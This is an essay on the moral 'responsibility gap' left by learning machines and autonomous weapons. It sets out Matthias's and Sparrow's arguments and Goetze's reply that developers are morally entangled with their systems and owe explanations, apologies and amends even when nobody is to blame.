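# Goetze's moral entanglement answer to the responsibility gap

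## Why Matthias and Sparrow say nobody can be held responsible

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own course of action without a human approving each step. A responsibility gap is a harm caused by such a system for which there seems to be no one whom others could justly hold responsible. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the example of a squadron of armed drones that mistakes a mountain village for an insurgent compound and fires on a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The developers did not intend this and may never have imagined it. The officers who sent the drones out did not pick the girl as a target. Goetze thinks putting the drones on trial would be an empty show, like King Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather.

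Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Goetze accepts their point that there may be nobody to blame, but holds that developers must still take responsibility.

### Control, knowledge and blame

The responsibility gap concerns moral responsibility, which is distinct from causal and role responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate the difference with a scientist who works with poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose to kill her colleagues, she is also morally responsible, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. She also has role responsibility, the duties that come with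 her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Humans plainly play a causal part in what autonomous systems do, and developers plainly have duties of care.

The claim that nobody can be held responsible is about what Goetze calls personal responsibility, which is responsibility for what one has done oneself and opens one to praise or blame. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for a wrong, whether that blame is resentment, a rebuke or a heavier sanction. People blame wrongdoers partly for retribution, but also to get them to see the moral reasons they ignored and to do better next time.

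Most philosophers think a person who causes a harm is blameworthy for it only if two further conditions are met. One is the control condition, which requires that the person had control over what happened. Philosophers disagree about what kind of control is needed. On the simplest view, the person must have intended the outcome. On John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's looser view, the behaviour must have come from psychological mechanisms that are the person's own and that respond to moral reasons.

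The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what could result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless unless his ignorance was his fault, for example because he didn't read a warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about whether John, to be responsible, must have believed that this very kind of injury might happen or only that someone might get hurt. The disagreement matters for learning machines because their makers usually know that the machines will make mistakes but not which ones.

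### The argument from lost control

Matthias uses the word "control" to cover both conditions. To have control, a person must know the particular facts surrounding the act, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over their own behaviour and its consequences.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer has control at first and passes it to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do.
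3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it runs, so the manufacturer cannot specify what it will do and the operator cannot predict it.
4. So for some of the things such a machine does, neither manufacturer nor operator has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
5. Society will not give up learning machines.
6. So society faces a growing class of harms for which, on the traditional rules, nobody is responsible.

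In the second premise, Matthias uses "manual" broadly enough that even a candle has one, since everybody knows what candles do. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode and the man could not have allowed for it.

Matthias admits that sometimes nobody is responsible for accidents with ordinary machines either. Suppose a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. There is a sandstorm, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician isn't responsible for the loss, and neither is anyone else. Society bears the cost of such accidents through means such as taxes and insurance.

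Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When a similar image appears later, it uses that estimate to decide whether to drive on or go round. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was correctly implemented and appropriate, since similar terrain can be expected to produce similar images. The decision also rested partly on data that the vehicle gathered after it landed, which no one on Earth had put into the program. So neither the operator nor the programmer controlled the decision that led to the fall.

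Matthias argues that such failures are part of the design of learning machines, rather than bad luck befalling a distant machine, as in the sandstorm case. Most of his paper explains how programmers got into that position. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can find and fix any error, so errors are always the programmer's own. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of steps, but anyone can still read the rules and correct them.

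With a neural network, nobody can read off what the system has learned or failed to learn, because its learning is stored in a large matrix of numerical weights. One can only feed in test patterns and look at the outputs. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, also removes the line between training and use. Matthias imagines sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, idle lifts should wait there, and once it ends, they should stop doing so. To adapt like this, the lifts have to try things out, and some of what they try will fail. The designer therefore has to permit errors, and can't fully test the system because it keeps changing.

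In genetic programming, the computer writes the code through rounds of variation and selection. The programmer lacks even the control that a neural network's designer has over its layout and what its inputs and outputs stand for. Finally, some agents, such as space vehicles and missile targeting systems, act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault only when it is too late to intervene. Matthias describes the whole development as a passage from coder to "creator of software organisms", in which the operating environment gains the influence that the programmer loses.

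The stages don't really form a single progression. A network that stops learning before release can be tested much more thoroughly than one that keeps learning, and a machine on Mars could run an entirely conventional program. The case for a responsibility gap is strongest where several kinds of loss of control occur together, as in the Mars vehicle that learns.

The argument is weaker for the lift. In Matthias's example, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach the minimum, but nobody can predict from this how long this executive will wait on this particular morning. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. But a manufacturer who knows that the lifts will sometimes serve people badly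 has foreseen harm of this general kind. Matthias gives two replies in footnotes. The first is that a statistic about lifts in general is no guarantee against error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. The second is that the manufacturer may indeed be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but that this is a different point. Whether it is a different point depends on how specific foresight has to be, and someone who thinks a general belief is enough will find the gap much narrower than Matthias does.

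The fifth premise, that society will keep these machines, depends on what they are used for. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would restore human control but defeat the program's purpose. In planetary exploration and traffic control, too, simple, checkable programs can't do the work, and most people would not accept leaving it undone.

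Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and separates them only where his argument requires it. Goetze rightly keeps them apart, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm without finding them at fault, as it does with the owners of straying livestock. Somebody may therefore be liable even if nobody is to blame, and Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about liability.

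Writers now apply the argument to systems far beyond lifts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends it to AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that trigger one another's behaviour until responsibility is spread across owners, users and designers. This is a somewhat different problem, which Lauwaert and Oimann call the problem of many hands. Their example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, though it was hard to say how much each of them was, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is. Matthias told The Irish Times, in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest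 problem with AI* (2023), that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

### The argument from a war crime

Sparrow asks a narrower question. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets itself. If such a weapon does something for which a human soldier would face a war crimes charge, who should stand trial? In Sparrow's case an aircraft under the direction of an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly shown that they want to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the sight would frighten other troops. (A note explains that these may be an observer's way of describing a complicated calculation.)

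Sparrow first considers the programmers. It is fair to hold them responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and the more autonomous it is, the more such choices it can make. Sparrow compares holding the programmers responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

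The armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. Officers who order an artillery barrage know that some shells may land off target, and they answer for any resulting deaths. Sparrow accepts that if autonomy were only unpredictability, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon would be in much the same position. But these weapons are promoted as hitting the right targets more reliably, so their autonomy must consist in making choices rather than in unpredictability. The officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it, and past some point it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the machine's choice.

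Matthias argues that nobody is responsible if nobody could predict or control what the machine did. Sparrow's condition is harder to meet. Sparrow thinks an officer who knowingly takes a risk with an unpredictable weapon remains responsible unless the machine really makes decisions. Sparrow leaves it "somewhat mysterious" what such decisions involve, because explaining them would require a theory of free will. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the argument has been controversial and probably depends on a richer notion of autonomy than many weapons will satisfy. Some weapons now in development may have no agency at all, in which case it is natural to treat them as tools that carry out a commander's intentions.

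The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone morally responsible means thinking it appropriate to praise or blame them, and so to reward or punish them. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow doubts that any of this would count as punishment, because punishment requires that the offender suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that, if the robot later turned out to be innocent, people would feel they had done it a serious wrong and owed it recompense. Sparrow does not expect machines ever to meet that standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war would no longer spare soldiers, since the machines would count as soldiers themselves.

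Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to show how a machine could be autonomous enough to release its commander from responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children don't fully understand the moral meaning of what they do, so it isn't appropriate to punish them. Sparrow argues that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Autonomous weapons seem likely to remain similarly in between for the foreseeable future.

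Sparrow's comparison can be used against him. Lauwaert and Oimann consider the same case, in which an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, and they expect most people to say that the officer is responsible. That seems the more natural verdict. Giving a child a rifle is terrible, and the child's freedom to choose whom to shoot hardly makes it less so. Sparrow could reply that we are blaming the officer for recruiting the child, not for the killing itself. That reply has some force, but it implies that somebody is usually to blame for something.

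Sparrow needs one more premise to conclude that autonomous weapons are wrong to use. He holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and counts this among the requirements of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in fighting. One reason he gives is respect for the enemy, since killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also owed an explanation of the deaths, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. His practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible, and he expects the lack of prosecutions to have a disastrous effect on how wars are fought.

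In any war, there will be some deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible, and Sparrow regards these as regrettable failures to meet the requirement. The requirement rules out a weapon only if using it typically results in such deaths. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, because no one decides who in particular they will kill.

Sparrow agrees that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but doubts that this arrangement would last. Air combat already leaves very little time to react, the radio links between weapon and operator are an easy target, and once one country fields weapons that need no approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer to identify which aircraft are hostile.

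### Adapt the rules or keep the weapons out of war

Matthias and Sparrow both reject simply picking someone to blame. Matthias calls this an injustice to people who lacked control, and Sparrow calls it a grave injustice to the officer. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge the gap. He concludes that moral practice and the law will have to change, but does not say how in the 2004 paper. Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to send such weapons to war, because their use is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

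Sparrow's argument differs from Matthias's mainly in its just-war requirement. Society can accept a lost Mars vehicle as a shared loss, but Sparrow denies that an army may accept the killing of surrendering soldiers in the same way. The requirement covers only deaths in war, so it gives no reason to give up lifts that learn or diagnostic programs, and Matthias's question is still open for those.

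## What moral entanglement is

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is sober, alert and keeping to the rules of the road when the child darts out. He could not have foreseen or prevented the accident, so he isn't to blame. Williams still expects him to feel differently about it from everyone else, even a passenger in the cab. He calls the driver's feeling agent-regret, a painful wish that something had not happened, felt by someone whose own action helped to cause it. The driver's friends will rightly try to comfort him by telling him that it wasn't his fault. But if he told himself so straight away and felt no worse than the passenger, most people would find it disturbing.

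In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) describes a father in a similar position. Alex's teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery, injuring several people and damaging property. Nobody coerced her, and she has no mental disorder that would excuse her. Alex did not put her up to it or drive her to crime by bad parenting. Still, he feels guilty, apologises to the victims and offers to help with their medical and repair bills.

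Suppose that Alex does none of this. He blames Betty, is sorry that people were hurt, and points out, correctly, that he had no part in her decision. A decent stranger would respond in the same way. But Alex is Betty's father, and it seems wrong that this makes no difference to how he responds, just as it would seem wrong for the driver to respond only as a passenger would.

### Responsibility for what others do

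Goetze classifies Alex's case as vicarious responsibility, which means being responsible, in some sense, for the behaviour of another person, group, animal or machine. Goetze lists seven types. Four of them cover an individual or a group being responsible for what another individual or group does. In the other three, an agent is responsible for the behaviour of an automaton, for what ancestors or predecessors did, or for the uncontrolled process that formed the agent's own character. Goetze holds that the theory applies equally to all seven, but the 2021 paper works through only three main cases, and none of them involves an automaton.

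One of the other two cases is about Celia, a citizen of a democracy that invades a small country rumoured to be building nuclear weapons. The country turns out to have no nuclear facilities, and the invading army commits war crimes. Celia has no post in the government or the army and didn't vote for the party in power. She is still ashamed, and she joins protests and gives money for relief. The third case is about Daphnée, a Canadian who finds out from family records that an ancestor owned slaves and that part of the family estate stands on land stolen from the Mohawk people. She starts supporting anti-racist and decolonisation movements.

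All three say that they are "taking responsibility", and Goetze distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. The first is accepting fault. When a journalist asked Donald Trump in March 2020 whether he took responsibility for delays in coronavirus testing, he said he didn't "take responsibility at all", rejecting the blame. People sometimes accept fault that isn't theirs, like an employee who takes the blame for the boss out of fear. If this were the only meaning, Alex would be mistaken, since he is not at fault.

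Taking responsibility can also mean assuming new obligations. Someone who takes responsibility for the department coffee machine must clean it and buy the coffee, and colleagues may be resentful if they find old grounds. The remaining sense is fulfilling obligations one already has. A politician who has made a harmful joke may owe the voters an apology, and takes responsibility by apologising. Someone can accept fault and still fail to do this, for example because guilt paralyses them. The politician's obligations come from wrongdoing, but Goetze thinks people like Alex can have obligations of this kind without having done anything wrong.

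### Does one have to make oneself responsible?

David Enoch, whose work Goetze builds on, thinks that Alex must assume new obligations. Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) sorts actions and events by their distance from a person's agency. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they admit it. Nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever they declare. Between these extremes is a penumbra, which may include the actions of one's country, the actions of one's young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own acts. Enoch holds that we are not responsible for things in the penumbra but can make ourselves responsible for them by an act of will, and sometimes have a duty to do so.

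Enoch has in mind responsibility as answerability, the obligation to explain, justify or apologise for something when asked, whether or not one is to blame. On this view, Alex at first has a duty to make himself answerable for the robbery. He owes the victims an apology only after he has done so.

Enoch illustrates a duty to acquire a duty with an example that Lane (2025) discusses at length in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*. A single parent is gravely ill and anxious about who will look after his daughter. You aren't close enough to him to be obliged to take her in, and closer friends would do so if he died, but none of them will promise it now. Enoch thinks you could be morally required to promise, because the promise would ease his anxiety, and you would then be bound by it. The example shows that the idea is coherent, but it doesn't show that Alex's case works the same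 way, because nothing has yet happened to the daughter that anyone has to answer for.

Enoch wants the extra step because of moral luck, the idea that things beyond a person's control can affect how that person deserves to be judged. If the accident itself made the lorry driver responsible, he would be responsible because of bad luck. On Enoch's view, the accident only gives him a duty to take responsibility, so luck changes only what his duties are, as it often does. Goetze could use the same defence, because Goetze doesn't think the accident makes the driver blameworthy, only that it leaves him with duties such as apologising. Luck can affect those duties as easily as it can affect a duty to take responsibility.

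Goetze argues that in cases like Alex's the extra step is redundant. When Alex shrugs off the robbery, we fault him for not apologising or helping, not for failing to place himself under an obligation to do so. So he must have had the obligation all along. Goetze admits that intuitions about these cases vary and that Enoch's account may fit other cases. The test is also hard to apply to a man who does nothing, because he behaves the same way whether he has ignored an obligation or never acquired one.

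Enoch therefore compares two drivers in a case where the child survives and the driver ought to visit the hospital several times to apologise. One driver never goes, and the other goes once and doesn't come back. Enoch thinks the first has failed to take responsibility, while the second has taken it and then failed to live up to it. Enoch objects that this difference disappears if both had the obligation from the start, because both have then simply failed to make the visits they owed.

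Goetze replies that the two drivers differ in how far they fulfil their obligations. The one who stays away fulfils none of them, while the other begins to but doesn't follow through. Treating this as a difference in degree rather than kind may not satisfy everyone who shares Enoch's intuition, but it explains why the drivers strike us differently.

Lane sides with Goetze and offers two further arguments. The first is that Enoch cannot easily explain why never visiting is worse, since the driver who never visits breaks only one duty, while the driver who visits once goes on to break several. This is weak, because a single serious failure can be worse than several small ones. The second argument is better, and uses a case in which Craig takes two women's car without permission to save a friend's life. We would find it very strange if someone said that Craig will owe the women an apology only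 after he has taken responsibility. He seems to owe them something as soon as he has driven off.

### Degrees of entanglement

Goetze accepts both accounts but applies them to different cases. Moral entanglement is Goetze's name for the ties of identity and agency that give one person reason to take responsibility for another's behaviour. The identity part comes from Enoch, who thinks morality sometimes requires us to think of ourselves in a particular role, such as parent. Enoch uses this to explain why Alex must assume obligations to the victims, but Goetze argues that it can equally well explain why Alex already has them. Ties of agency arise when a person's own activities contribute to what someone else does.

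Entanglement comes in degrees because these ties vary in how much they matter to who someone is. Being a parent usually matters a great deal, but it may matter less once the children are grown up or estranged. Goetze names only the two ends of the scale and describes the degrees in between through variants of the cases.

| Degree of entanglement | What taking responsibility involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
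| Minimal | Nothing is required | Celia lives abroad and has few ties left to her country |
| Weak | Assuming new obligations | Celia pays little attention to politics or civic life |
| Around the midpoint | Fulfilling obligations one already has | Alex and Celia as first described |
| Strong | Accepting fault | Alex told Betty to commit the robbery |
| Maximal | Treating the behaviour as one's own, so that responsibility is no longer vicarious | The mental processes that produce a person's own behaviour |

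The maximal case draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. They think young children do not yet regard the mechanisms behind their behaviour as their own, and that becoming a responsible person partly means coming to see them that way. Goetze suggests that a technology could become part of someone in a similar way if it extended that person's agency.

Small changes can move a case along the scale. If Celia lives abroad but chooses to keep identifying with her country, she may be back near the middle. Goetze places Daphnée at the midpoint but allows that others may put her lower, because the wrongs are more distant from her. Goetze also thinks people sometimes demand too much, as when they expected all Muslims to answer for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Goetze calls this overreach but doesn't work out a rule for recognising it, and concedes that the degree of entanglement can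 be hard to judge.

### What Goetze takes from Wolf

Susan Wolf thinks that a good person takes on more responsibility than strict fault would assign. In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), she changes Williams's example so that the driver is slightly negligent. Two drivers have put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident ten percent more likely. One of them kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. Wolf holds that they deserve equal blame because they are equally at fault, but that the driver who killed the child ought to feel worse and do more. If he calmly reflected that thousands of people are just as careless, he might be right about how much he is at fault, but he would be treating the child's death as if it had little to do with him.

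Wolf says this driver lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it are ready to answer for their actions and the consequences, and they take a broad view of what those are. If they break a vase, they will offer to pay for it even if it isn't clear whose fault the accident was. The same offer from a bystander would be kind but slightly puzzling. Wolf thinks this readiness is a virtue partly because it resembles generosity. It also keeps people connected to others, whereas people cut themselves off from those they affect if they disown everything beyond their own will. Like other virtues, it can go too far, and Wolf doubts that all Germans ought to feel responsible for the Third Reich.

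Goetze agrees with Wolf that the limits of responsibility are often unclear and that we should take responsibility liberally. Goetze thinks the limits are unclear partly because "responsible" and "taking responsibility" have several meanings. Goetze also thinks the virtue of taking responsibility liberally already has a name, since we call people who have it responsible. But Goetze thinks Wolf goes too far if she means that people should accept fault for much that isn't clearly their doing. Blame requires some way of attributing the bad outcome to the person, and even self-blame seems too much in Alex's case.

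It isn't obvious that Wolf means this. Wolf says that guilt is out of place where someone has done nothing wrong, and that agent-regret may be appropriate there. But one of Wolf's examples of the virtue is an agency head who offers to take the blame for harm the agency's practices caused, so Goetze's worry has some basis. Wolf and Goetze differ more deeply over what the victims can expect. Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, which gives people more than justice requires. Goetze thinks Alex has an obligation to make amends, so Betty's victims have a complaint if he does nothing.

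### From identity to uncertainty

Goetze's 2021 paper defines entanglement by ties of identity and agency. *Mind the Gap*, the 2022 paper, gives a larger role to the unclear limits of responsibility. There, entanglement arises when it is uncertain how far one's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does. For example, parents help make their children who they are, although the children act for themselves. An employee of a firm that damages the environment may have had no direct role in the damage, but cannot clearly separate their own agency from the firm's.

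Identity now mainly determines how strong the entanglement is. A tie that is central to who someone is creates an obligation to take responsibility, while a weaker tie creates only a pro tanto reason to do so, which other considerations can outweigh. Goetze also writes of people "taking on" the duties that a person at fault would have had, which sounds closer to Enoch's view than the 2021 paper did.

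The lorry driver fits the new account less easily. Goetze says the driver is entangled with a past version of himself, because he will wonder what he could have done differently. Lane agrees that the driver has obligations but doubts they are vicarious, since he is not responsible in anyone else's place.

The change also affects who counts as entangled. The 2021 account covers Daphnée as a descendant who has benefited from slave-owning. It is hard to see how an account based on uncertainty about her own agency could cover her, since the slave-owning ended long before she was born and she certainly took no part in it. Under the new account, having brought Betty up gives Alex an additional reason to take responsibility. Goetze stipulates that Alex's parenting did not drive her to crime, but few real parents in his position could be sure of that.

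## How Goetze's account answers Matthias and Sparrow

Developers are in much the same position as Alex, and Goetze's 2022 paper bases an argument on this similarity. Developers helped make the thing that did the harm, it acted without their approval, and they can't say how much of what it did was their doing.

1. When an autonomous system causes harm, no human clearly meets the conditions for blame.
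2. People can have reason, and sometimes an obligation, to take responsibility for behaviour they are not to blame for, if they are morally entangled with whoever or whatever behaved that way.
3. Developers are entangled with their systems, because their choices shape what the systems do and because their profession puts them in the best position to foresee and correct harm.
4. So developers ought to take responsibility for the harm their systems cause, even if nobody is to blame for it.

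The second premise rests on ordinary practice, as in Alex's case. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, much as we would expect a tipsy adult to do after knocking over the gravy boat. Goetze thinks people have this practice partly because those who are hurt need care, and often there is no wrongdoer to provide it, or the victim does not want to see the wrongdoer again.

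For the first premise, Goetze draws on Matthias's points about control and prediction, and adds that the programmers, managers and employees behind a system mostly work in teams, so it is hard to justify singling anyone out. Rigorous testing helps developers predict what a system will do, but users often set systems up in ways developers did not anticipate.

But Goetze's conclusion is more cautious than Matthias's. Matthias says it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, whereas Goetze mostly says that it is hard to show that anyone is to blame. Goetze has to be cautious because, in the 2022 paper, entanglement comes from uncertainty about where one's own agency ends. If it were certain that developers' agency had no part in the harm, the account would give them no reason to do anything about it. So Goetze has to show that developers contribute to what their systems do even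 when they don't control it.

### How developers are tied to their systems

Goetze takes the tie of agency from Deborah Johnson (2006), who argues in *Computer systems* that computers are not moral agents, because they never intend to act. But Johnson thinks they carry the intentions of their designers, who set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. No programmer specifies each page of results that a search engine returns, but programmers decided what kinds of input it would take and what kinds of output it would return.

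Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns which methods work best. Over time, its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks this makes no difference, because the program still learns in the way someone programmed it to.

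Goetze applies the idea to machine learning. A developer chooses the training data, writes the reward function (the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training), adjusts other settings, and decides when the training has succeeded. These choices influence everything the system later does, even though the developer doesn't choose each action, so there is no clear line between what the developer did and what the system did.

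One of Matthias's cases fits this well. The designers of the lung cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks they chose correctly, and that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He seems right about blame. But when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis, it is partly because the designers preferred false alarms to missed cancers. It would be odd for them to regard that patient's ordeal exactly as a stranger would.

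Developers are less closely connected to what a machine does if it keeps learning after its release. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which experiments with its gait at home, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. No developer decided that a galloping dog was ready for use in homes, because the dog did not gallop when it left the factory. Goetze could reply that somebody decided what would count as an improvement and let the dog keep learning around children. Those decisions contributed to the accident, but they amount to taking a risk. Johnson similarly says that the designer and user of the program that plants worms are engaging in risky behaviour and should be careful. If the risk was unreasonable, the developers were negligent and deserve ordinary blame. Entanglement matters when they took every reasonable precaution and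 the child was still hurt.

The other tie is professional. Goetze holds that when a system causes harm, being the professional who designed or deployed it becomes a morally important part of who that person is, as being a parent does when their child hurts someone. Goetze's reason, which comes from the computer ethicists Donald Gotterbarn and John Ladd, is that computing professionals are usually in the best position to anticipate and correct harm.

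This would be a weak reason on its own. A passing doctor may be in the best position to help an injured stranger, but has nothing to apologise for. Goetze similarly complains that proposals relying on professional codes don't explain why developers are responsible, beyond the fact that they are well placed to act. So the tie of agency must be what makes the harm the developers' business. Their professional position then helps to explain why the duty falls on them more than on others who contributed.

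A job may also be less important to someone's identity than parenthood, and Goetze measures the strength of entanglement partly by importance to identity. Some programmers see their work only as a way to earn a living, and it would be perverse if they owed victims less than colleagues who love the job. Goetze may have an answer in the 2021 paper, where he follows Enoch in asking how morality requires people to think of themselves, which may differ from how they actually do. But then Goetze needs an argument that morality requires programmers to think of themselves as tied to their products, and the comparison with parents doesn't provide one.

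*From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) extends moral entanglement beyond autonomous systems to machine-learning scientists whose published claims others cannot replicate. The paper argues that scientists are strongly entangled with their own changing scientific selves, and that answering for such claims is part of their role.

### A drone strike and a loan refusal

Goetze's main example is an armed drone that kills a child. A second version of it is based on an experience of Paul Scharre, a security expert who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. The Taliban sent a small girl to scout, and she spotted the team and radioed their position. Scharre says nobody on the team suggested shooting her, although the laws of war would have allowed it. He worries that an autonomous weapon would not distinguish what is legal from what is right. If a drone shot such a girl, there might be no crime to prosecute,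 but someone should still answer to her family.

Goetze holds that the developers, military personnel and policy-makers connected with the killing are entangled with the drone, because their choices, values and intentions contributed to what it did. In Goetze's view, they should apologise, compensate the family or community if they can, and explain what happened and why. The developers might also change the system to prevent similar deaths and review how they build such systems. Goetze adds that perhaps they should instead drop their military contracts and campaign against autonomous weapons.

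Goetze doesn't say how to divide these duties among possibly hundreds of people. This matters less for apologies than for blame, since several people can each owe an apology without anybody working out their shares of the fault. It does matter for compensation, because the family should receive it only once and somebody has to decide who pays. The family may also want an explanation from someone who knows the whole story, but with a large system there may be no such person.

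Praise normally requires control, as blame does, so if nobody is to blame for a system's failures, nobody deserves ordinary praise for its successes. Goetze thinks entanglement still entitles developers to some credit when their systems do good, like proud parents or the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger. This argument has force even for people who doubt that entanglement exists, because it would be inconsistent for developers to accept congratulations for a success they didn't foresee but say that an unforeseen failure has nothing to do with them.

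Goetze uses a more everyday case in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A student with no credit history applies for a loan. The student could mention being a student to a human adviser, which might bring a better offer, and could ask for the reasons for a refusal. If the reasons were bad, the student could complain to a supervisor or regulator. A computer system that doesn't collect information about student status can't take it into account, and it may be unclear whom to complain to. Goetze thinks the developers, and the bank's staff who deploy and maintain the system, should be available to explain its decisions, apologise for mistakes and bias, and do what they can to fix them. If nobody can explain how the system decides, Goetze thinks they should replace it.

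The example illustrates the tie of agency well, since somebody chose which questions the system would ask. It is less convincing as a responsibility gap, because leaving out an obvious question is an ordinary design mistake. Goetze notes that researchers had described bias in computer systems nearly thirty years earlier. A developer who trains a system on a bank's past decisions should know that those decisions may be biased, and so may well be blameworthy.

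The post calls the duty forward-looking because it is about putting things right rather than deciding who deserves blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term more narrowly. Of the four responsibility gaps it lists, only one is forward-looking: nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The three backward-looking gaps are that nobody is to blame, that nobody can explain a decision to others, and that public institutions give citizens no explanation. What Goetze asks of developers would help mainly with explanation and to some extent with prevention, but it leaves the gap in blame open.

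### The reply to Matthias

According to Matthias, when we call someone responsible, we mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise them. He thinks both require control. Goetze agrees that blame does, but thinks people can owe explanations, apologies and amends for things they didn't control, as the parents at the dinner do.

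Goetze's account is a good reply to Matthias's claim that traditional concepts cannot bridge the gap. Matthias considers only two traditional options: holding the manufacturer or operator responsible, or holding nobody responsible and sharing the cost. Ordinary morality also allows a blameless person to take responsibility, even in the case of a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Society can bear the cost, as Matthias says, but the technician should still explain the loss, and would seem strangely detached if he felt no worse about it than everyone else.

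Matthias could object that apologising and paying compensation are also burdens, and that it is unjust to impose them on people who lacked control. This objection has some force where the compensation is large. But developers control how they respond once the harm has happened, and Goetze says refusing to take responsibility can sometimes be a further wrong. A developer who knows the robot dog hurt the child and ignores the injury has chosen to do so, even though they had no control over the dog. Blaming the developer for that choice is consistent with everything Matthias says about control.

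Explanation is a harder problem, because the developers of a neural network can describe the data, the reward function and the tests, but often not why the system did what it did. The advice in the Blog of the APA post to replace systems that nobody can explain conflicts with Matthias's premise that society will not give up learning machines. A bank could probably manage with a simpler scoring rule, but a program that diagnoses cancer where there is no senior pathologist would be much harder to replace. Patients there might reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain to no diagnosis.

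Matthias also wanted a legal answer, which Goetze's account doesn't supply. A court couldn't use it to decide whether the makers of the lift must compensate the executive who missed a meeting, or how much they should pay. Goetze intends it to supplement legal and professional rules. Matthias later proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility that could apply to machines, in *From coder to creator* (2009), and suggested that the concept of "quasi-responsibility" might also help. Goetze wants only humans to bear responsibility. In 2023 Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Goetze's post mentions institutions but emphasizes individual professionals, who can rarely compensate victims or withdraw a product on their own.

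### The reply to Sparrow

Goetze's 2022 paper discusses autonomous weapons but never cites Sparrow, so any reply to Sparrow on Goetze's behalf is a reconstruction. Both writers compare developers to the parents of grown children, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow uses the comparison to argue that programmers are not responsible. Goetze expects even the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime to respond much as Alex does, unless they are estranged from their child.

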